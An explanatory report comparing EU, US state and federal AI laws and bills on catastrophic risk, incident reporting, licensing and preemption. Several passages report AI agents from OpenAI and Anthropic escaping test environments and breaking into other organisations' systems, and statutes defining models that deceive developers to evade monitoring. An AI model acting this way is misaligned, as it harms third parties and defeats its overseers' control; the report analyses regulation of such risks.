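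A government could therefore avoid the safeguards by giving the job to a different agency. Verfassungsblog suggests that other laws or a future court ruling may limit the exception's impact. In the meantime, the passengers have lost the AI Act's protection and are unlikely to know which agency is watching them.

The exemption is narrower for models than for systems. It refers only to "AI systems", whereas the Act's research exemptions explicitly cover "AI systems or AI models". So a developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe appears to keep its duties for that model even if an intelligence service is a customer. The text is less clear about a model that a contractor builds solely for a defence ministry. That gap matters because such a model might have the most dangerous capabilities, and the public could not check its safeguards.

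### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The tiers do not all apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation that lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates to 27 July for its entry into force. Combining the timelines in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* and Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* with the Commission's announcements gives these dates:

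| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material; marking duties for older generators | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
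| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. According to a Council of the EU briefing on the proposal, no AI system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so other rights tied to that label are also delayed. A rejected job applicant can still rely on data-protection and discrimination law but must wait until December 2027 for the Act's right to an explanation.

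For now, the EU enforces its rules on the most capable models but not its main rules on hiring or credit. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes this to late technical standards and member states' delay in setting up the necessary authorities. The high-risk rules need standards for many kinds of product and working authorities in 27 countries, whereas the model rules needed one code and one central regulator. These reasons don't suggest that security crowded out consumer protection, and the same amendment added the bans on intimate images and child abuse material, which protect individuals.

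The Omnibus also clarified which infrastructure software is high-risk. The preamble now excludes functions that solely improve performance, efficiency or convenience from "safety functions". A program that only makes a grid cheaper to run should therefore stay outside the high-risk tier, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

### The first inquiries

The Commission's new powers faced a test almost immediately. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July. The officials could not compel answers until two days later. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the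 European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Commission asked about external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

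On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

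The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing or development that takes place before a system or model reaches the market. Lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. Although an agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, this definition fits the tests badly because nobody intended them to leave the laboratory.

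The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use. The mention of development would be largely redundant if the duty began only at release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the duty falls on companies that place a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before release.

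How far the exemption protects the companies may therefore depend on which models they were testing. It offers little protection for a model already on sale in Europe, because it covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. If the model was an unreleased prototype, the companies' reading of the text is the stronger one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a developer can place a systemic-risk model on the market by building it into a system that the developer puts into service, even for internal work. But internal use counts as putting a system into service only if it takes place in the EU, and a test on American servers may not meet that condition.

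A separate security law would have the same gap if it also applied only from the point of sale. Closing the gap would require duties that start in the laboratory, and legislators could write those into a general AI law too.

The inquiries also give some support to those who want faster emergency powers. About five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still reading replies. Part of that delay was due to the date its powers began, and hearings protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but an attacker with a stolen model would act sooner than that. Diplomatic pressure could slow enforcement further. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under its digital competition rules.

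## Catastrophic-risk and consumer laws in American states

The EU put security risks and consumer harms into one Act, but American states have written separate laws for them, which allows a rough comparison. California, New York and Illinois regulate catastrophic risk from the most capable models, while Colorado regulates automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire or insure. In California, New York and Colorado, lawmakers first passed a stricter version and later settled for one that relies mainly on disclosure.

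### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

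Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement or compulsory audit. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 training operations, so it still sorts models by size. In its findings, archived by AGORA, the legislature conceded that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require another law. The legislature therefore responded to the veto mostly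 by requiring less of developers, and much less by changing which models the law covers.

### Three laws from one template

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York has followed it closely with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one core template.

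Both copy SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same three dangers: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft); and escape from control. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model must contribute materially to the harm.

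The 10^26 threshold includes compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release a model, protect its weights and manage the risks of using it inside the company. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments. They must also send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

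None of the states sets the tests or the acceptable level of risk. Each company writes its own standard, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it or makes a materially false statement about it. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also lets a company limit its obligations by promising little. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but not face those penalties.

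New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of its law. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendment removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but it also broadened the definition of catastrophe by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50.

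The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes beyond California's law in some ways. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and is funded by large developers. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns the company. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the act gives the office no power to reject a model as unsafe.

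The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is distinctive in requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, which is easier to establish than whether the model is safe.

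### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 act required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination, and presumed that they had done so if they met certain documentation duties, according to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Businesses that used high-risk systems had to assess the systems' effects and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general.

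Business groups called the act vague and expensive, and lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, arguing that the act violated its freedom of speech. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one.

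Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. For a job applicant, it works like this:

1. Before the employer uses the software, it must give the applicant a clear notice, which can be a prominent public one.
2. If it rejects the applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played and how to find out more, including which data it used.
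3. The applicant can ask the employer to correct factual errors in that data, but not the score itself.
4. The applicant can also ask for a review by someone with the authority to overturn the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Colorado's retreat is poor evidence that catastrophic risk crowds out consumer protection, because the state had no frontier-model law to compete for attention and the pressure came from businesses, the court and the federal government. Frontier laws lost their strictest duties in much the same way, so putting a harm in its own category did not protect strong rules in either field.

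The laws differ more in who learns about a problem:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Software that materially influences listed decisions |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Same, plus ownership filing | Same, plus filing and yearly audit | Explain adverse decisions; offer correction and human review |
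| Incident report to officials | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Notice to affected people | None | None | None | Before the decision, and within 30 days of an adverse one |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $20,000 per violation |
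| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

In the three states with frontier AI laws, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the Illinois penalties and dates. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start of Colorado's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May.

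Colorado's penalty per violation is much smaller than the others, but the state's consumer statute generally counts each affected person as a separate violation. An employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could in theory owe $20 million. BillTrack50 (2026) describes a 60-day period for fixing problems, so the employer would probably get a chance to do that first. A developer that concealed a catastrophe from California would owe at most $1 million for that violation.

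A fine this small would not change the decision of the firm in the earlier liability example, which lost $40 million a year by taking a precaution that benefited society. Even if the firm had promised the precaution in its framework, breaking the promise would be profitable unless California collected the maximum fine at least 40 times a year. Bad publicity may matter more to a large developer than the fine.

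### What the thresholds leave out

Exclusions narrow the definition of catastrophic risk beyond its numerical thresholds. It excludes help that consists of information already available elsewhere in a similar form. A fall in a company's share price never counts as property damage. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs and lawful federal activity.

Theft of a model's weights is a more surprising gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model, most governments would call that a national security emergency. Under all three laws, the theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they protect weights, but that clause would not require them to report a theft until someone was hurt or killed. The laws focus on catastrophes and leave out much of what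 a security agency worries about.

### A $900 million attack

Suppose a frontier model, acting without supervision, breaks into an electricity company's network and destroys equipment and data worth $900 million, but nobody is hurt. The legal outcome depends on which law applies and which version of it.

| Law | Result |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm, because the damage exceeds $500 million |
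| Original RAISE Act (replaced) | Below the $1 billion threshold, but probably reportable within 72 hours |
| SB 53, final RAISE Act, Illinois act | Probably not reportable |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not covered |

The current frontier laws make harm reportable if it results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". An attorney general could argue that the attack foreseeably risked more than $1 billion in damage and that this risk partly materialised. The developer would reply that the harm never reached the scale the statute defines, which seems the more natural reading. The clause on loss of control doesn't apply, because it also requires death or injury. That leaves the clause on deception, which applies if the model deceived its developer to evade monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increased catastrophic risk as a result.

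The state would lose the early warning, but the law would still partly cover the attack. The threshold applies to the risk a developer can foresee as well as to the damage that follows, and a model that can do $900 million of damage can probably do $1.1 billion. A large developer should therefore have covered such attacks in its framework, and the state could penalise it for ignoring its own safeguards. The electricity company could also sue, since all three laws leave other legal remedies intact.

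Small changes in the facts could alter the result. If the company also lost $300 million in sales, the total would exceed $1 billion, but the statutes leave unclear whether lost sales count as lost "property". If the model caused the same damage to another company a month later, the total would reach $1.8 billion, but probably across two incidents. A developer would have to answer these questions within days of an attack, before anyone knows the cost.

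The original RAISE Act had a better solution than lowering the threshold to $500 million, which would only create the same problem at $450 million. It required a report of events such as a model acting without a user's request, or someone stealing its weights, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A near miss could qualify, however little damage it caused. The final law lets New York's new office consider additional reporting requirements, so the state might restore some of the original rule by regulation.

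An example of this gap occurred in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. They caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so SB 53's clauses on harm would not have required a report to California, although the European Commission considered the incidents serious enough to demand documents.

### Between the two kinds of law

Separate laws can also leave some harms uncovered. Of the three harms in the earlier example, Colorado's law covers unfair job screening and the frontier laws cover the worst attacks on a power grid, but neither covers bad medical advice from a chatbot. Colorado's law regulates decisions about access to health care, and it exempts general chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A patient harmed by such advice must rely on general consumer and injury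 law. A single AI law would not necessarily do better, since the EU's high-risk tier may not cover the same chatbot if it is not a medical device.

Colorado's law also contains a security exemption. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities that involve tools for cybersecurity, preventing money laundering and countering terrorist financing. Someone denied a bank account because such a tool flagged the application may therefore have no right under this law to an explanation or a human review. Banks have a good reason not to tell criminals how they detect them, but an innocent customer with the same name as a suspect needs a correction as much as a rejected job applicant does. The legislature could have kept the right to correct personal data and limited only the right to an explanation.

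### Whether states can judge security risks

Critics of state laws reasonably object that an emergency-services office has no spies, few staff with security clearances, and no way of knowing whether a hostile group plans to use a particular model. A state that blocked a model on security grounds would therefore largely be guessing. The Constitution also gives the federal government the main responsibility for defence and foreign affairs.

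The current laws mostly avoid this problem because they don't require states to make that judgement. A state can tell without secret intelligence that a company has failed to publish its framework or skipped a test it had promised to run. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

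The statutes also accommodate federal authority. Developers may redact published documents to protect national security, but they must describe the reason for the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. California can forward incident reports to the federal government, and may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but only for federal rules that also require independent audits. Congress could still override the state laws. But when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he argued that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reports.

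The reply is convincing for disclosure but weaker for anything beyond it. The objection is strong against a rule like the original RAISE Act, under which New York's attorney general might have had to persuade a court that a model created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, perhaps without seeing the most relevant intelligence. Even now, an official who receives a report that a model deceived its developer must decide how urgent the report is. State officials can also do little to check a claim that national security requires a redaction. Illinois's auditors will be better able to check because they see the full documents, but they won't have classified information about attackers either.

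### Compliance and enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the four current laws whose main duties already apply, and there is little public record of how it works. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework and a transparency report, but it is much harder to check whether they are true. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, but it creates no inspectorate to test models.

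All three states with frontier AI laws keep incident reports confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries from 1 January 2027. New York must do so from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Colorado has even less of a track record, because a court blocked its first law before it was due to take effect in June. Businesses there must begin providing explanations and human review on 1 January 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for writing rules on both.

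California's first summary may be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, this could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that the worst events, such as an attack causing $900 million in damage, fell below the thresholds.

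## Bills in Congress and the power to override states

Congress could override the state laws, and several members have drafted federal replacements. Most of their bills start from a similar idea of catastrophe, but they differ over who should test a model, who may stop one, and whether states may still add their own rules.

### A federal category for catastrophic risk

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and use the states' thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Developers would have to publish a safety framework or face fines of up to $1 million a day. They would report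 incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, and licensed private auditors would check developers twice a year, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*.

Seven weeks later, the two sponsors and four colleagues from both parties turned the draft's core into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each of which also carries the duties of the tier below:

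| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the last 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

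The bill counts spending as well as revenue, which closes a gap in the state laws. A start-up with $400 million in revenue avoids those laws' main penalties, but under this bill it would be a large developer if it had spent $1 billion on its models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines incidents more broadly. Under the bill, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so is loss of control of a model. The $900 million attack in the earlier example would therefore probably be reportable. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents might be too, although the bill's definitions don't explain "loss of control", and a company could argue that an agent carrying out its assigned task was never out of control.

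Two other provisions are weaker than they look. The verifier must judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and the bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. In the liability example, the firm's model causes an expected $200 million of harm a year. If the model also brings society $1 billion a year in benefits, it passes without the $50 million precaution, even though that precaution would prevent $100 million of harm. It passes because the test compares having the model with not having it, and doesn't consider whether another safeguard would be worth its cost. Federal rules on minimum requirements could correct this, but the bill doesn't require them to.

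The other weakness is that the regulator may raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law.

The penalties clearly improve on the states'. The firm in the example loses $40 million a year by taking the precaution. If its framework promised the precaution and the firm broke that promise for a year, a fine of $1 million a day could reach $365 million. Complying is then cheaper on average if the chance of the full fine is above about 11%.

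### Stricter bills in December

By December, there were three main proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table uses Trahan's summary for July and the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) for the rest.

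| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New office in Commerce | New office in Commerce | New office in Commerce | New office in Commerce |
| Who examines models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators | Independent verifiers |
| Before release | Developer's own framework, under federal minimum rules | No binding federal safety standards | Must meet government standards | Needs government approval |
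| Power to stop a model | Temporary emergency orders | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Mostly overridden | Kept | Kept | Kept |

SAFE also goes further than the other bills in two ways. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help people who never chose the product, though a developer may still lack the assets to compensate them. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Consumer protection could not justify a limit that applies before there is a product.

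Some bills separate security from other harms less firmly. A July bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that seriously threaten "national security, national economic security, or public health or safety", and includes any model that someone could modify to have such abilities. This avoids an arbitrary compute threshold, but a developer would struggle to know in advance whether the definition covered its model. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, lists national security alongside civil liberties and labour markets. A narrower bill from December 2024, summarised in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an office to evaluate models for national security risks, but it lapsed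 with that Congress.

### An intelligence agency or the Commerce Department

The choice of reviewer partly determines what kind of risk a law covers. The American AI Security Act, which reached Congress on 18 September 2026, would make review by the National Security Agency mandatory (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Developers currently give the government early access voluntarily under Order 14409. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, in charge of testing. Another Senate measure would instead have the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer regulator, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

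The NSA is skilled at hacking and can compare a model's abilities with what it learns about attackers' plans. But it has no comparable expertise in pathogens, and its review would rely on classified standards and involve a conflict of interest over unrepaired software flaws.

The Commerce Department is easier to hold to account. Under the July FRONTIER bill, it would have to publish proposed rules and take comments before adopting them. It also has some experience with security decisions through its export-control powers. But it exists largely to promote American business, so it may be slow to restrict a product it wants American companies to sell abroad.

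These agencies could divide the work. A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young would require the NSA only to issue guidance on protecting AI from foreign adversaries (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a published scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A civilian regulator could then make the decisions, with the NSA advising on cyberattacks. This seems better than giving the NSA the final decision on risks outside its field, but it would work only if the NSA were willing to share what it knows.

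### Government testers or independent verifiers

SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on private verification organisations instead.

The obvious worry about private verifiers is that the developer hires them. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one, and with only a handful of very large developers, losing one customer could ruin it. The July FRONTIER bill has several safeguards against this:

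1. A verifier must obtain a federal licence by showing that it is independent of the AI industry and by submitting the tests and benchmarks it intends to use.
2. It can see a developer's unredacted records at any time.
3. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
4. If a model that it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, it loses its licence, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

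The last rule gives verifiers a reason to report problems, because they could lose their licence if they stay silent. It may also encourage them to report trivial problems to protect themselves. The rule depends on somebody discovering that the verifier was wrong, which may never happen if the danger is rare.

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business, and those with security clearances could use classified information about attackers. But they are harder to recruit, since AI companies pay far more than the civil service, and they answer to political appointees, who may favour one company. Government evaluation and private verification could check each other, with private verifiers doing routine work and a smaller government team repeating some of their tests. None of the main bills appears to rely on that combination.

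### A licence or an emergency order

Under a licensing system such as MONITOR's, a developer cannot release an advanced model until the government approves it. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would similarly keep an advanced system out of interstate or foreign commerce until it met the required safety criteria. An emergency power, by contrast, lets companies release a model until an official finds a reason to stop them.

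The July FRONTIER bill describes such a power in detail. Suppose a verifier finds that a new model can disable grid controllers across the country:

1. The verifier refers the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order that suspends the model. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. The order expires after 45 days.
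3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick administrative hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
5. Congress receives a copy of every order.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violation would be a crime.

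Licensing requires the developer to prove that a model is safe enough, while an emergency power puts the burden of proof on the government. As earlier sections explained, neither side can easily prove much about a catastrophe without precedent, so who bears that burden may decide many cases. Licensing also delays harmless models. If 20 frontier models a year each waited 60 days for approval, the total delay would be 1,200 model-days, even if only one model was dangerous. An emergency order would delay only the dangerous model, but it depends on someone noticing the danger in time, and it comes too late once the developer has published the weights. These differences suggest requiring a licence only to publish the weights of the most capable models, and using an emergency power for models that companies keep on their own servers, where a suspension still works.

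Licensing tied to release would also not cover the 2026 break-ins, because they happened during testing. The FRONTIER bill's emergency orders could cover development and internal use, and SAFE would have models tested before internal use. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing models in the FRONTIER bill after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a separate bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

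The July FRONTIER bill also tries to stop the executive from improvising. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This is a good answer to critics who fear that presidents will use old security powers for new purposes, but it has a loophole. An official could still use export controls by saying that a model threatens national security in some other way, for example by helping a rival's army. Because national security is broader than catastrophic risk, the bill would leave much of the executive's discretion intact.

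Anthropic, an AI company, circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. A new security statute could therefore reduce the government's powers as well as extend them.

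### Why the category matters to the states

The Constitution lets valid federal law override state law, which lawyers call "preemption". Defence and foreign affairs are mainly federal responsibilities, while states have long protected consumers, patients and workers. If a risk counts as a national security risk, the case for exclusive federal control is stronger, because one state's mistake could affect the whole country's relations with a rival.

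Congress doesn't legally need the security label, however, because its power over interstate commerce also lets it override state consumer laws. LawAI gives the example of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which restricts states' own requirements for medical devices but also sets up extensive federal regulation. The label matters more as a justification for overriding state laws and as a limit on which ones Congress overrides.

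The Trump administration has wanted broad preemption of state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and asked his advisers to recommend legislation. The order could not override state law by itself. The advisers made their recommendations in March 2026. A commentary in ArcaMax quotes their central demand, that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and their argument that states should not govern "areas better suited to the Federal Government".

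| Proposal | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14365 | Nothing directly, but their laws face lawsuits | In the legislation it requests: child safety, data-centre infrastructure, their own purchase and use of AI |
| March 2026 framework | Laws that unduly burden AI, including rules on its development | General laws on children, fraud and consumers; zoning; their own use of AI |
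| June draft | Laws that specifically regulate the development of any AI model, for three years | Laws on use and deployment |
| FRONTIER, July | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules on use, protection of minors, their own purchase and use of AI |
| December bills | Little or nothing, where state law is stronger | Stronger state laws |

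The June draft shows how a security justification can extend to laws unrelated to security. It divided authority between development and use rather than between security and consumer protection. Colorado's rules on hiring decisions would mostly have survived because they regulate use. But a state law requiring developers to test a hiring model for racial bias during training would regulate development, even though it has nothing to do with national security. A document from Trahan's office, described by Roll Call, confirmed that the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would also have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal version.

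The July bill was more precise because it tied preemption to a defined category. States would lose three kinds of rule about catastrophic risk from frontier models and keep the rest. A clear boundary around security risks can protect state consumer laws as well as displace state security laws, which is one of the better arguments for a separate category. But consumer laws are protected only if the statute defines the category tightly. A bill that preempted every state law "affecting national security" would invite years of litigation over whether it covered state laws on hiring software used by defence contractors.

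### Should federal control be exclusive?

In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (2026), the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Spencer Amdur argue that Congress, not the states, must act decisively to control a technology central to national security and foreign relations. This argument is strong when applied to licensing. If 50 states could each refuse a model, the most cautious state would in effect set national policy without answering to voters elsewhere. A state might also negotiate with foreign governments about shared limits, or publish details that the federal government was trying to protect.

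The argument is weaker for disclosure, since a company can send the same incident report to California and the federal government. It also depends on Congress acting, but preemption could come with weak federal rules or none.

The economic case for exclusive federal regulation doesn't depend on security. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) assesses a frontier AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Londoño argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it preempts state law, because a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The James Madison Institute counted more than 1,000 AI bills from lawmakers in 45 states by July 2025. That figure overstates the burden, since most bills never become law and the three states with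 frontier laws copied one template. But those laws already differ on audits and deadlines, and a small developer feels the cost of each difference more than Google does.

OpenAI has proposed a bargain that it calls "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress would write the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. Companies would get one set of rules, and people in the other 47 states would gain protection. But if the rules proved too weak, no state could respond before Congress did.

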